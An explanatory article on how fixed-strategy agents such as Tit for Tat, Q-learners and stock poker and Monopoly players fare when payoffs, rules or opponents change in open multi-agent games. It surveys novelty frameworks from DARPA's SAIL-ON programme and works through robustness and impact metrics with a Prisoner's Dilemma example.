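# Robustness of fixed-strategy agents to novel conditions in open multi-agent environments

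## What is a fixed-strategy agent, and what makes its environment open?

A fixed-strategy agent is a computer program that acts on its own, following a rule that its designers set before deployment and that does not change afterwards. Many game-playing, trading and control programs work this way. An open multi-agent environment is a setting that the program shares with other agents and that can change in ways its designers did not list in advance. For example, the payoffs may shift, a rule may lapse, or an unfamiliar opponent may arrive. Researchers who study robustness measure how much of their performance these agents keep after such a change, and look for designs that lose less.

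In game theory, a strategy is a rule that maps what an agent has observed so far to its next action. Machine learning calls this a policy. A strategy is fixed if it does not change after design time. An adaptive agent changes its strategy, or its model of the world, while it is operating.

### The Prisoner's Dilemma and Tit for Tat

Much of the evidence on fixed strategies comes from one small game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma two players each choose to cooperate or to defect, without seeing the other's choice. In the notation of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, both receive R (the "reward") if both cooperate and P (the "punishment") if both defect. A player who defects alone receives T (the "temptation"), and a player who cooperates alone receives S (the "sucker" payoff). The game is a dilemma when T > R > P > S. Defecting then pays more whatever the other player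 does, since T beats R against a cooperator and P beats S against a defector. Two players who both reason this way end up with P each, although they could have had R. Kejriwal, Thomas and Li (2026), in *Characterizing Robustness of Strategies to Novelty in Zero-Sum Open Worlds*, a study of thirty agents under twenty changes of payoff, start from these values:

| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
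|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | R = 6 | S = 0 |
| Agent defects | T = 10 | P = 1 |

In the iterated form, the same two players meet for many rounds, so a move can reward or punish what the other did earlier. Patient players can then sustain cooperation, provided they do not know which round will be the last. In the late 1970s and early 1980s, the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran computer tournaments of this game, and, as *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) recounts, a very simple entry called Tit for Tat out-competed far more elaborate ones. Tit for Tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move, without reference to the payoffs R, S, T or P.

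### Fixed action, fixed rule, fixed weights

"Fixed" can refer to an agent's action, its rule or the weights of a trained model, and one of these can stay constant while another varies. An agent that always defects has a fixed action. Tit for Tat has a fixed rule, but its moves depend on its opponent's. It cooperates throughout with an opponent that always cooperates and defects from the second round on against one that always defects.

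Language models are harder to classify because their weights, the numbers set in training, usually stay frozen in use while their input grows as a game goes on. Das and Dube (2026), in *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games*, had a model with 14 billion parameters play thirty rounds against fixed opponents, and put the payoffs and a record of the ten most recent rounds into each prompt. In one game against an opponent that always cooperates, the model cooperated for seven rounds, then defected in every round from the eighth on. Defection was the most profitable reply, and the model switched to it without any change to its weights. In *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025), language-model players also detected mid-game changes in an opponent's strategy and adjusted their play. By the definition above, a frozen model with a fixed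 prompt format still has a fixed strategy, because the same history yields the same probabilities for the next move, although anyone who saw only the moves would probably call it learning.

The hardest cases for the label are the Q-learners, three of which are among the thirty agents that Kejriwal and colleagues took from a public Python library of strategies named after Axelrod. A Q-learner keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of what each action a is worth in each situation s, and revises it after every move:

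Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) · Q(s, a) + α · [r + γ · V(s′)]

Here r is the payoff just received, V(s′) is the best estimate the agent holds for the situation it has now reached, α sets how fast new experience displaces old, and γ sets how much the future counts. In the source code of the Axelrod library, the situation consists of the opponent's last twelve moves plus a tally of its cooperation. The "Arrogant" learner has α = 0.9 and γ = 0.1, the "Hesitant" one α = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, and the "Cautious" one 0.1 for both. (Kejriwal and colleagues describe the Cautious learner as the one with more look-ahead. With these settings it looks ahead less than the Hesitant one.)

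These agents change their estimates during play, and they compute r from the match's own values of R, P, S and T. If an experimenter changes the payoffs, a Q-learner therefore learns from the new ones, whereas Tit for Tat has no input that would reflect the change. Twelve moves can form 4,096 patterns and a match in the 2026 study lasts 100 rounds, so a Q-learner can learn much only against an opponent whose play repeats itself. As *Learning through Probing* (2018) notes, players in the library carry no acquired state between matches, so the learning does not accumulate.

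To decide whether an agent's strategy is fixed, it seems better to ask what information reaches its rule and what the agent can alter in response. One could instead call a whole learning procedure a fixed strategy, since it too maps past observations to a next move, but then every learning algorithm would qualify and none would count as adaptive. Kejriwal and colleagues treat every agent as immutable, although their appendix describes agents ranging from simple fixed baselines to adaptive algorithms and reinforcement-learning models. The Q-learners' code doesn't change, but the estimates that decide their moves do.

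### Closed and open worlds

Classical machine learning assumes that every class of object a system meets in use has already appeared in its training, which *AI Autonomy* calls the closed-world assumption. For a game-playing agent, the equivalent assumption is that the default game never changes and only the dice and the other players' decisions vary. Open-world AI drops this assumption. *Introduction to open-world AI* (Holder, Langley and colleagues, 2025) characterises the field by sudden, unannounced changes that degrade an agent's performance because its designers did not anticipate them and its training data did not cover them.

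The meaning of "open world" has shifted over time. Dietterich (2024), in *AI in Open Worlds*, traces the term to a 2008 address by Eric Horvitz, who used it mainly to mean a complex world. In Dietterich's own 2016 address, it meant a world with unknown failure modes and novel categories and behaviours. Xu (2024), in *What Do You Mean by "Open World"?*, separates partially open worlds from fully open ones and argues that only a fully open world is adequate for evaluating intelligence, though the others remain useful research tools if researchers examine the assumptions behind their systems. Laboratory work on novelty can hardly be fully open, because somebody has to write the change into the simulator. Experimenters can at most hide the change from the agent and its designers.

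Multi-agent researchers also use "open" in a narrower sense. A closed system has a constant set of agents that all start together, whereas agents in an open system may enter and leave at any time without necessarily notifying the others, according to *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (2017). *PLATO* (2026) distinguishes agent openness (agents join or leave), task openness (tasks appear or disappear) and frame openness (an agent's goals, preferences or capabilities change). The MOASEI contest series tests all three. *Second MOASEI Competition at AAMAS'2026* (Patino, Billings and colleagues, 2026) describes a firefighting track in which fires ignite at random, agents drop out, and the range and capacity of their equipment vary.

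An environment can be open in either sense or both. A ride-sharing system has open membership because passengers keep appearing, but it holds few surprises for a designer who knows this and can plan for it. A match between the same two players becomes an open world when someone reverses the payoffs, even though its membership stays fixed.

Other agents are a source of change even when the rules stay the same. An agent's expected return depends on its own strategy and on everyone else's, so it can change while the environment and the agent's own policy do not, as *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) states formally. For example, over 100 rounds with the payoffs in the table, Tit for Tat collects 600 points against an opponent that always cooperates, but only 99 against one that always defects, with nothing in the first round and 1 point in each of the others.

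*A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (Hernandez-Leal, Kaisers and colleagues, 2017) uses the terms non-stationarity and the moving target problem for the difficulty that arises when other agents may change their behaviour. It gives the example of a predator that must decide whether its prey will keep moving in the same way, change slowly or change drastically. Real cases include attackers who vary their behaviour so that security guards cannot predict it. Learning agents struggle because the best response keeps changing. A fixed-strategy agent's response is chosen in advance, so its designers are in effect betting on which other agents it will meet.

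### Reasons to study agents that cannot adapt

The practical reason to study fixed-strategy agents is that many deployed systems are fixed in this way. Updating a fielded system may be impossible, or too slow to reduce the risk, and Kejriwal and colleagues hold their agents constant for this reason. Fixed strategies also have an advantage, because whatever inspectors learn about them before deployment still applies in the field, whereas an adaptive agent may by then be running a strategy that nobody has examined. This makes certification possible, but the certificate covers only the test conditions, which may not hold in an open world.

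Fixed agents also help researchers compare other agents under the same conditions. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) tests models against deterministic strategies, so each model faces identical opponent behaviour and differences between models cannot come from opponents adjusting to them. Most importantly, fixed agents provide a baseline for measuring the value of adaptation. The only team that submitted a final entry to the 2026 MOASEI contest entered a ride-sharing planner that recalculated its routes whenever a passenger appeared. Patino and colleagues report that it delivered 13.62 passengers per episode on average, with slightly shorter waits than any baseline that delivered passengers. A simple greedy rule delivered 15.38, and its passengers spent about a third as long in the car, so without this comparison it would have been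 easy to overrate replanning.

Much of the research on novelty grew out of a programme of the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) called Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty, or SAIL-ON. DARPA (2019) announced it on 14 February 2019, arguing that AI systems that excel at chess and Go adapt poorly to the shifting conditions troops face. The call for proposals, DARPA's *Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty (SAIL-ON)* (2019), describes the shortcomings of earlier approaches: expert systems were brittle and expensive to keep up to date; the Go program AlphaGo Zero and the poker program Libratus generated their own training data in games whose rules never varied; and makers of autonomous vehicles dealt with surprises by retraining on many more miles of driving. DARPA defined novelty as situations that violate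 an agent's implicit or explicit assumptions. It wanted scientific principles for quantifying novelty, systems that act effectively in novel situations, and demonstrations in several domains, one of them military.

SAIL-ON ran until 2023, with ten teams building agents and six evaluating them. According to Holder and colleagues, a firewall separated the two groups because designers cannot be surprised by a test they wrote themselves. Each trial compared an adaptive agent with a state-of-the-art baseline agent that could not adapt. The baseline usually lost performance and did not recover. Some non-adaptive agents, however, proved resilient because their approach did not depend on the details that had changed. A fixed strategy is therefore not always fragile, which matters for reading the 2026 study. SAIL-ON funded that study, whose stated goal is to demonstrate the need for learning by showing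 how fragile fixed strategies are.

Kejriwal, Kildebeck and colleagues, in *Challenges, evaluation and opportunities for open-world learning*, distinguish weak, semi-strong and strong forms of open-world learning. They argue that a fully developed system should be antifragile, meaning that it gets better at handling adverse events by going through them, as the immune system does. An agent with a fixed strategy can at most be robust, because its strategy doesn't change with experience.

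### Zero-sum games, poker and Monopoly

In a zero-sum game, one player's gain is exactly the other's loss. Every finite two-player zero-sum game has a value, an average result that each player can guarantee against any opponent. Guaranteeing it may require a mixed strategy, which chooses among moves at random with set probabilities. In rock-paper-scissors the value is zero, and a player can guarantee it by playing each move with probability one third. The more general concept is the Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. John Nash proved that every finite game has at least one if players may use mixed strategies. Outside two-player zero-sum games, however, an equilibrium strategy does not guarantee a player the equilibrium result against opponents who play something else.

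This is the strongest guarantee that theory offers for fixed agents, but it covers only changes in the other player's behaviour, not changes in the rules. In rock-paper-scissors, an agent that plays the even mixture breaks even on average against every opponent, including one who changes tactics halfway. Suppose the rules then change so that a win with rock earns the winner two points instead of one, and the loser loses two. If the agent keeps to the old mixture, an opponent who always plays rock gains a third of a point per round from it on average.

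The Prisoner's Dilemma itself is not zero-sum. With the payoffs in the table, the two players receive 12 points in total if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. Kejriwal and colleagues rescale the results so that the two scores in a match add up to 1. Two agents that cooperate throughout therefore each score 0.5, as do two that defect throughout.

Heads-up Texas Hold'em is poker for two players. Each receives two private "hole" cards from a deck of 52, and up to five shared cards are dealt face up, three on the "flop", one on the "turn" and one on the "river". Players bet before the flop and after each of these stages. They may check (stay in without betting), call (match the other's bet), raise, go all-in (bet all their remaining money), or fold (give up the pot). If nobody folds, the best five-card hand wins. A flush (five cards of one suit), for instance, beats a straight (five in sequence).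 The game is zero-sum because one player's losses are the other's winnings. Neither player sees the other's hole cards, and luck strongly affects any single hand. The fixed agents in the 2026 study are mostly crude. One calls before the flop only with a pair of sevens or better, or with certain high cards.

Monopoly has more players and more rules. *Generating Novelty in Open-World Multi-Agent Strategic Board Games* (Kejriwal and Thomas, 2025) presents a version built into a simulator called GNOME, in which four players roll two dice and move around a board of 40 spaces. They can buy the properties they land on and collect rent from others who land there. A player who owns every property of one colour has a monopoly and may add houses and hotels, which raise the rent steeply. Each trip round the board earns $200, far too little to cover such rents for long, so players go bankrupt until one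 is left and wins. GNOME's stock agents range from a simple one that never trades or builds to a hybrid that uses reinforcement learning for some decisions, such as whether to buy a property, and hand-written rules for the rest. Although the hybrid learned part of its strategy in training, it does not adapt to novelty during play.

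## What counts as a novelty?

SAIL-ON defines novelty as a violation of assumptions "about agents, the environment, or their interactions", as quoted in conference slides on novelty in military settings by Chadwick, Soultanian and colleagues (2022). The examples in DARPA's announcement fit this definition. An adversary's surprise action violates an assumption about agents, and unfamiliar terrain violates one about the environment.

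Researchers differ on whose assumptions these are. Doctor, Kejriwal and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Estimating Domain Complexity Across Domains*, place them in the agent's model of the world, while Holder and colleagues refer to the designer's assumptions. The difference is small for an agent that plans with an explicit model. Tit for Tat has no model, so its assumptions exist only in someone's reasons for choosing it, such as the belief that mutual cooperation has a higher payoff than mutual defection. Suppose R, the payoff for mutual cooperation, drops from 6 to 0.5 while P, the payoff for mutual defection, stays at 1. Two Tit for Tat players who have been cooperating will continue to do so and get 0.5 each per round, although mutual defection would give them 1 each. For fixed strategies, the designer's assumptions are therefore the ones to examine.

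On either reading, novelty is relative to an agent. *NovelGym* (Goel, Wei and colleagues, 2024), which presents a simulator for testing agents in changing grid worlds, calls novelty "intrinsically agent-relative" and counts something as novel for an agent that has not experienced it and cannot derive it from what it knows. If someone flips the layout of a room, this is a novelty for an agent that navigates by a stored map, but may not be for one that steers by laser distance readings. A novelty can also be irrelevant to the agent's task. The height of a lamp may be new to a robot vacuum cleaner, but it does not affect cleaning the floor.

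Doctor and colleagues also use a second definition, under which a novelty is any element of the environment that was absent from the agent's training. This definition is easier to check, but it doesn't always agree with the first. A chessboard in a new colour may be absent from training without violating any assumption of a program that receives its opponent's moves as text. The second definition is also hard to apply to hand-written agents like Tit for Tat, which were never trained.

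### World, observation and agent

*A Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty* (Boult, Grabowicz and colleagues, 2021) puts these ideas into mathematical form. At each time t the world is in a state w, a list of numbers that describes whatever is relevant to the task. The agent receives only an observation x = p(w), which often has fewer numbers than w. The perceptual operator p covers the sensors and any processing outside the agent. A recognition function f takes x and the agent's internal state and returns a new internal state and an action. The action affects the next state of the world, but the world may also change in ways that no known rule predicts.

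In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, for instance, the world state includes the payoffs, the opponent's program and all the moves so far. For Tit for Tat, only the opponent's last move matters, and f copies it.

To decide whether a state is new, one needs a record of earlier states and a way to compare them. The record E contains every world state the agent has been through, whether or not the agent remembers it. A dissimilarity function D assigns a number, zero or higher, to each pair of states, according to how much they differ for the purposes of the task. A threshold δ sets how large a difference still counts as "the same". Boult and colleagues use one function and threshold for the world (D_w and δ_w) and another for the part of it that the agent can observe (D_o and δ_o). They then define three basic types of novelty:

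- A state w′ is a **world novelty** if it is too dissimilar from everything in the record, that is, if the minimum of D_w(w, w′) over all w in E exceeds δ_w.
- It is an **observation novelty** if the minimum of D_o(w, w′) over all w in E exceeds δ_o.
- It is an **agent novelty** if f cannot match the observation to any internal state, or assigns it to a state reserved for novel inputs.

In general, only an oracle (an imaginary observer with complete information) can establish that something is a world novelty. A change in probabilities can qualify even if nothing visibly new appears, as when a fair die in Monopoly is replaced with a loaded one that has the same six faces.

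Many fixed-strategy agents have no internal state reserved for novelty. Tit for Tat, for example, copies its opponent's last move, which is always a cooperation or a defection, so nothing that happens in the game can be an agent novelty for it.

The last element is regret, which measures what the agent's action cost compared with the best action a* in the same state:

regret(w, a) = loss(w, a) − loss(w, a*)

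World regret measures an agent's choice against an oracle's, while observation regret can measure it against the choice of the best agent that sees only the observations. Suppose a poker player holds a strong hand and the opponent holds a slightly stronger one. An oracle would fold, but a perfect player who cannot see the opponent's cards would call, so calling has high world regret and no observation regret. An agent's own estimate of its regret can also mislead it, because a good decision on limited information can still turn out badly.

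Boult and colleagues combine these elements into further kinds of novelty, which the following table illustrates with examples from games.

| Kind | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Imperceptible | World novelty without observation novelty | The payoffs change, but the agent observes only moves and the opponent plays as before |
| Ignored | World or observation novelty without agent novelty | An opponent plays an unprecedented sequence of moves, and Tit for Tat copies each one as usual |
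| Faux | Observation or agent novelty without world novelty | A transmission fault garbles the report of a familiar move |
| Managed | World novelty with little or no regret | Every payoff rises by one point, and an agent that was playing the best reply still is |
| Nuisance | World regret and observation regret differ significantly | A poker opponent starts to read marked cards, which the agent has no means of noticing |

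The kinds of novelty overlap. A payoff change that Tit for Tat cannot observe is both imperceptible and ignored, and it is also managed if copying the other player's last move remains a good reply. Boult and colleagues advise experimenters to avoid nuisance novelties or allow for them in the scoring. Otherwise, a test may penalise an agent for not acting on information it could not have had.

### When a large change does no harm

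Boult and colleagues tried their framework on CartPole, a standard single-agent test. A cart carries an upright pole, and the agent must keep the pole from falling by pushing the cart left or right. The agent fails if the pole tilts more than 12 degrees or the cart moves more than 2.4 units from the centre. The world state includes gravity, the two masses, the length of the pole, the strength of a push and any sideways force on the cart. The agent observes only the cart's position and velocity and the pole's angle and angular velocity.

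Their agent was near-optimal and did not adapt. It used the equations of motion, with fixed values for everything it could not observe. At each step it simulated both pushes and chose the one predicted to leave the pole closer to upright and motionless. It gave most weight to the pole's angle and none to the cart's position or velocity.

They measured the dissimilarity between an old world and a new one by the agent's prediction error. For each state the agent met in the new world, they applied the action that would be best in the old one, compared the next observation in the two worlds, and averaged the squared difference over the run. Ordinary distance between lists of numbers would have depended on the choice of units and given weight to quantities that hardly affect the outcome. With their measure, two runs of the same world from different starting positions have a dissimilarity of zero.

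As expected, dissimilarity grew with the gap between the agent's assumed values and the real ones, for both the strength of the push and the sideways force. But reasonable changes to gravity, pole length or the strength of the push did not affect the agent's score, even though the agent kept simulating a world with the old values. Boult and colleagues describe this as surprising. Performance collapsed only at the extremes, where the push was too weak to counter gravity or so strong that it immediately threw the pole past the limit. A sideways force, however, lowered the score, and the loss grew with the difference between the real force and the assumed one.

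A sideways force changes which push the agent should choose. If something is pushing the cart to the right, the agent should probably push left. A change in gravity doesn't have this effect, because the agent should push right when the pole leans right, whether gravity is weak or strong. The harm a change does therefore depends on whether it alters the best action, and the size of the change is a poor guide to that harm.

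The same is true in the Prisoner's Dilemma. An agent that always defects against an opponent that always cooperates earns T = 10 per round, while cooperating would earn it R = 6. If R rises to 9.9, defection is still the best reply and the agent has no regret. A further rise of 0.2, to 10.1, makes cooperation the best reply, and the agent loses 0.1 per round by defecting. At R = 14 it loses 4 per round. The agent has regret once the best action changes, and the amount depends on how much less the old action earns than the new best one.

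Regret and score can also diverge. In CartPole, a sideways force stronger than the agent's push brings the pole down whatever the agent does. The score collapses, but regret is zero because no strategy would have done better. A designer can therefore use regret to identify losses that a better strategy could prevent.

The CartPole result may not carry over to multi-agent settings, for two reasons. First, the agent had only two actions, and a model can be quite wrong and still rank two actions correctly. This is less likely when the actions differ by small amounts, as bet sizes can. Second, CartPole has no other agents. In a game, a change that leaves one player's best reply the same may alter the opponent's, so the first player then faces different moves.

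### The eight levels of the SAIL-ON hierarchy

SAIL-ON's researchers also classified novelties by the part of the world that changes. Holder and colleagues present the final version of this "novelty hierarchy", which has eight levels, each with an example from chess.

| Level | What changes | Chess example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Objects | Things that have no goals | The board gains extra columns |
| 2. Agents | The kinds or attributes of other agents | The opponent uses a new opening strategy |
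| 3. Actions | The behaviour of other agents | The opponent takes more time per move |
| 4. Relations | Static properties that link several entities | Rooks and bishops swap starting positions |
| 5. Interactions | Dynamic properties of behaviour that affects several entities | Capturing an opponent's piece also removes one's own |
| 6. Environment | Elements that do not depend on any specific entity | Every three turns, all pieces move forward one square |
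| 7. Goals | The objectives of other agents | A player must capture one piece of each type to win |
| 8. Events | Series of state changes that do not each result directly from an agent's choice | Captured pieces return after a delay |

The labels vary between publications. *Open-World Learning for Radically Autonomous Agents* (Langley, 2019) lists the nine varieties that SAIL-ON had in 2019: object classes, object attributes, representations, relations, interactions, capabilities, environment, goals and context. Doctor and colleagues call the sixth level "Rules" and define it as global constraints that affect all entities. The boundaries are also unclear. For example, a new opening strategy appears under Agents, but it could equally belong under Actions as a behaviour.

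SAIL-ON's hierarchy of novelties began as a tentative ranking by difficulty, from which Langley derived the hypothesis that agents should recover more easily from changes to categories and attributes than from changes to interactions and capabilities. Later versions dropped the strict order. Doctor and colleagues report that the teams added grades of easy, medium and hard to the levels, and Holder and colleagues concluded that there was no clear way to measure a task's difficulty in advance. Some of SAIL-ON's agents could identify the kind of novelty they had met, but this did not significantly help them adapt. The levels are thus more useful for checking that a set of tests covers many kinds of change than for predicting how much a change will harm performance.

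### Environment transformations

In *A Framework for Characterizing Novel Environment Transformations in General Environments*, Molineaux, Dannenhauer and Kildebeck (2023) set out to make the hierarchy precise. Groups in SAIL-ON had applied its informal definitions by different standards. The distinction between objects and agents depends on what counts as goal-oriented behaviour, and according to the official notes, people would disagree about that.

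The framework divides an environment into its dynamics and a scenario generator. The dynamics are the types of things that exist, the actions available, and the events and processes that change the world. The scenario generator draws starting states at random and contains the formula for each agent's performance. An R-transformation edits the dynamics, for example by adding an action, removing a precondition or changing the probability of an event. A T-transformation edits the scenario generator. A novelty is a sequence of such edits, written in a formal language based on one that planning researchers already use.

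For example, four edits to a multi-agent version of CartPole introduce a limit on pushing. They create a push budget, set it to 100 for each agent at the start, subtract the force of each push from it, and forbid pushes whose force exceeds the remaining budget. Another novelty, at the agent level, changes only the other agents by making their pushing force a random number between 0.5 and 1.5.

Molineaux and colleagues provide a logical test for each of the eight levels, which takes a sequence of edits and returns yes or no. A sequence is a goal novelty if it replaces the performance formula. To be an object novelty, it must add a type of object, add a property to a type of object, or change how the starting values of such a property vary. The affected property must also play a part in the dynamics or the performance formula, so purely decorative changes do not count.

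The tests are precise, but their results depend on how the modeller describes the environment, as Molineaux and colleagues acknowledge. For example, a change of payoffs in the Prisoner's Dilemma can be either a goal novelty or an interaction novelty. It is a goal novelty if the modeller computes performance directly from the moves, because new payoffs then require a new performance formula. It is an interaction novelty if each move adds to a running tally of the points one player has won against the other, because new payoffs then alter the effect of an action on a quantity that links two agents. The framework also cannot express changes in what an agent can observe, such as the loss of a satellite positioning signal.

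Molineaux and colleagues define novelty as a difference between two environments, regardless of what any agent has experienced. They argue that under an agent-relative definition like that of Boult and colleagues, two agents face the same novelty only if their earlier experiences were identical, which makes it hard to compare agents fairly. They grant that the agent-relative view is better for judging how well prepared a particular agent is. Goel and colleagues combine the two views by distinguishing transformations from novelties. A transformation is a change from an environment E to a different environment E′, and it may or may not be a novelty for a given agent. This seems the clearest usage for experiments with fixed strategies, in which many agents undergo the same change.

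### Openness of agents, tasks and frames

Another way to classify change is by what varies while the system is running. The set of agents varies under agent openness, the set of tasks under task openness, and the agents' goals and abilities under frame openness.

*PLATO*, which presents a method for training teams under agent and task openness, states both formally. Let N_t be the set of agents and X_t the set of tasks at time t. A generator function Ψ builds the current game from a base game M:

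M_t = Ψ(M, X_t, N_t)

Whenever either set changes, Ψ updates the possible states, the available actions, the rules for how the state changes and the rewards. In a simulated wildfire, each fire is a task. When a fire ignites, the task set X_t gains a member and every firefighter can choose to fight it. When a firefighter runs out of suppressant and leaves, the agent set N_t loses a member.

Openness in this sense need not involve novelty. The *PLATO* policy scores each fire that is currently burning and uses the scores to choose an action, so an additional fire violates none of its assumptions. A sixth fire is a novelty for a policy with one output for each of five fires, numbered at design time, because that policy has no output for it. This difference exists even though both policies can be fixed after training.

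The two classifications also differ in what they include. The SAIL-ON definitions exclude new instances of a familiar type, so the arrival of another ordinary firefighter is agent openness but not a novelty in the hierarchy. If a familiar firefighter begins to pursue a different goal, the change is both a goal novelty and a case of frame openness. *PLATO* leaves frame openness to future work. Frame openness may be the hardest of the three for a fixed strategy to handle, because the agents and tasks stay the same and the change can be detected only from the agents' behaviour.

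*Modularity and Openness in Modeling Multi-Agent Systems* (2013) treats openness as a matter of degree, measured by the minimum number of steps needed to restore a required property after a new agent is added to a model of the system. A perfectly open system needs no steps, while at the other extreme the designers must rebuild the model from scratch. The count depends on which agent arrives and which property is required. The measure suits fixed strategies well because they cannot carry out any of the steps themselves, so someone has to intervene whenever the count is above zero.

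### Can a list of changes define novelty?

Langley favours a constructive theory, which defines novelties by the operations that produce them. It describes an environment by its setting in space and time, the structures in it (including agents' beliefs), the processes that change those structures, and constraints such as physical laws, goals and social norms. A novelty is a transformation of one or more of these elements. Langley's main example is an underwater vehicle built for coastal waters that enters a region with strong currents, unfamiliar kelp and aggressive predators. Other transformations might change who counts as an ally or revise the rules of a race. A complete theory would include a formal language for all such transformations, and Molineaux and colleagues offer their framework as an example of one.

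Boult and colleagues argue that any constructive theory of novelty must be incomplete, because a specified set of worlds with an enumerable set of transformations between them is by definition a closed world, however large. They instead propose implicit theories, which provide a test for novelty but no procedure for producing it. They compare this to defining a curve by an equation f(x, y) = 0, which determines whether any given point lies on the curve even if nobody has a procedure for drawing it. Similarly, the dissimilarity function and its threshold determine whether a given state is novel. Constructive models can be consistent with this definition, but it does not require one.

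The constructive approach makes experiments possible, because researchers can repeat a change exactly, apply it to many agents, or draw changes at random from a defined space. They can also test general hypotheses, such as Langley's proposal that global changes do more damage than local ones but that agents recover from them faster, because global changes generate more data to learn from. Only the claim about damage could apply to a fixed strategy. The implicit approach has a wider reach, because it can be used to classify events that nobody listed beforehand. Investigators need this when a deployed system fails in an unexpected way.

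The implicit approach still requires somebody to choose the dissimilarity function and the threshold in advance, and Boult and colleagues warn that novel states may affect a task in unpredictable ways. The function also compares states along a given set of dimensions. Boult and colleagues mention the possibility of an invisible pendulum that hangs above the CartPole and sometimes hits the pole. Their list of world variables does not include any for the pendulum, so an analyst would have to add them before the function could register the pendulum directly.

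Boult and colleagues appear to be right about the logic, but for testing, it matters more who knows what is on the list. Changes an experimenter has listed in advance can still surprise the agent and its designers, and SAIL-ON's firewall was meant to preserve that surprise. Holder and colleagues concede that true open-world tasks are the ones nobody has considered yet, even in simulation. The 2026 study by Kejriwal and colleagues is constructive in this sense, since they specified new payoffs for the Prisoner's Dilemma and, in poker, altered the meaning of rules or restricted the players' decisions. Strictly speaking, their results apply to those changes, and extending them to others needs a separate argument.

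Detecting a novelty may not require a list of possible changes. Prijatelj, Ireland and Scheirer (2025), in *Identifying Information from Observations with Uncertainty and Novelty*, generalise the framework of Boult and colleagues and treat an observation as novel when it rules out every hypothesis the agent holds. Suppose an agent assumes that its opponent always cooperates, always defects or plays Tit for Tat, and the agent itself cooperates in the first round. If the opponent cooperates in the first round and defects in the second, all three hypotheses are false. The agent then knows that it is facing something new, but not what it is. If the hypotheses allow for chance, the agent cannot be certain and needs a probability threshold, which brings a risk of false alarms. Tit for Tat has no hypotheses, so its designers would have to add a separate detector.

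## How is the damage done by a novelty measured?

The simplest way to measure the damage is to compare an agent's scores before and after the change. This is harder with several agents, because each agent's score depends on which others are present, and a change that hurts one agent often helps another. Kejriwal and colleagues therefore have every agent play every other agent, first under the default rules and then under each novelty, and compare the two sets of results.

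### Agent matrices

The results for n agents form an n × n agent matrix A. The cell A(i, m) holds agent i's score against agent m, scaled so that the two players' scores add up to 1. Agents do not play themselves, so the diagonal holds a placeholder. The matrix A⁻ records results for the default game, and a separate matrix A_j⁺ records results for each novelty N_j.

Per-agent robustness is an agent's average score against all the others under one novelty:

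r_i(j) = 1/(n − 1) · Σ A_j⁺(i, m), summed over all m ≠ i

Global impact is the average distance that the cells move under one novelty, whether up or down:

Impact(N_j) = 1/(n(n − 1)) · Σ |A_j⁺(i, m) − A⁻(i, m)|, summed over all i ≠ m

With k novelties, each agent has k robustness values. To decide whether they differ from its baseline score b, which is the average of its row in A⁻, Kejriwal and colleagues use a one-sample t-test. It divides the gap between the mean of the k values and b by the standard error of that mean:

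t = (mean of r − b) / (s / √k)

Here s is the standard deviation of the k values. For k = 20, a t above 2.86 or below −2.86 is significant at the 99% level.

The name "robustness" is a little misleading because the formula contains only the score after the change. Kejriwal and colleagues call an agent robust if its values vary little and stay close to its old score, but they also expect robust agents to have values narrowly spread around a high score. An agent that did badly in the old game and does well in the new one can fit the second description but not the first.

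### A worked example

The following example is not in the study, but it applies the formulas to three agents using the study's payoffs and match length. Cooperator always cooperates, Defector always defects, and the third agent is Tit for Tat. The baseline payoffs are R = 6, S = 0, T = 10 and P = 1. Novelty 20 changes them to R = 6, S = 15,200, T = 1,110 and P = 1, so the largest payoff now goes to a player who cooperates while the other defects. Novelty 9 sets R and P to 60 and both S and T to 20,000. None of the three agents takes the payoffs into account, so they make the same moves under all three sets of payoffs and only their points differ.

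| Points after 100 rounds | Baseline | Novelty 20 | Novelty 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperator v. Defector | 0 : 1,000 | 1,520,000 : 111,000 | 2,000,000 : 2,000,000 |
| Cooperator v. Tit for Tat | 600 : 600 | 600 : 600 | 6,000 : 6,000 |
| Defector v. Tit for Tat | 109 : 99 | 1,209 : 15,299 | 25,940 : 25,940 |

An agent's payoff share is its points divided by the total points in the match. At baseline, for instance, Defector gets 10 points against Tit for Tat in the first round and 1 in each of the other 99, so its share is 109/208, or 0.524. Its share against Cooperator is 1, which makes its average share 0.762.

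| Mean payoff share | Baseline | Novelty 20 | Novelty 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperator | 0.250 | 0.716 | 0.500 |
| Defector | 0.762 | 0.071 | 0.500 |
| Tit for Tat | 0.488 | 0.713 | 0.500 |
| Global impact | – | 0.461 | 0.175 |

Under novelty 20, the shares move by 0.932 in the match between Cooperator and Defector, by 0.451 in the match between Defector and Tit for Tat, and by 0 in the match between Cooperator and Tit for Tat. The global impact is the average of these three numbers, 0.461. By these measures, novelty 20 severely harms Defector, and novelty 9 makes all three agents equal.

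### What payoff shares hide

The two shares in every match add up to 1, so the average share of the whole group is 0.5 under any novelty. If one agent's average falls, another's must rise. The measure can therefore show that a novelty changes how the agents rank, but not that it makes fixed strategies worse off as a group. This is a problem because the study aims to show that fixed strategies are fragile.

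In heads-up poker, which is zero-sum, payoff shares lose little information. The Prisoner's Dilemma is not zero-sum, as Kejriwal and colleagues acknowledge, and some of their conclusions hold only for the normalised scores. The total points in the example show how much the normalisation removes:

| Total points from two matches | Baseline | Novelty 20 | Novelty 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperator | 600 | 1,520,600 | 2,006,000 |
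| Defector | 1,109 | 112,209 | 2,025,940 |
| Tit for Tat | 699 | 15,899 | 31,940 |

Under novelty 9, both players receive the same amount in every round, so the choice of strategy doesn't affect their shares. It does affect how much they receive, because each player gets 20,000 when their moves differ and 60 when they match. Tit for Tat, which soon matches any opponent that keeps repeating one move, ends up with less than a sixtieth of what the other two strategies collect. Kejriwal and colleagues write that novelty 9 makes the choice of strategy irrelevant to the payoff, but this is true only of shares.

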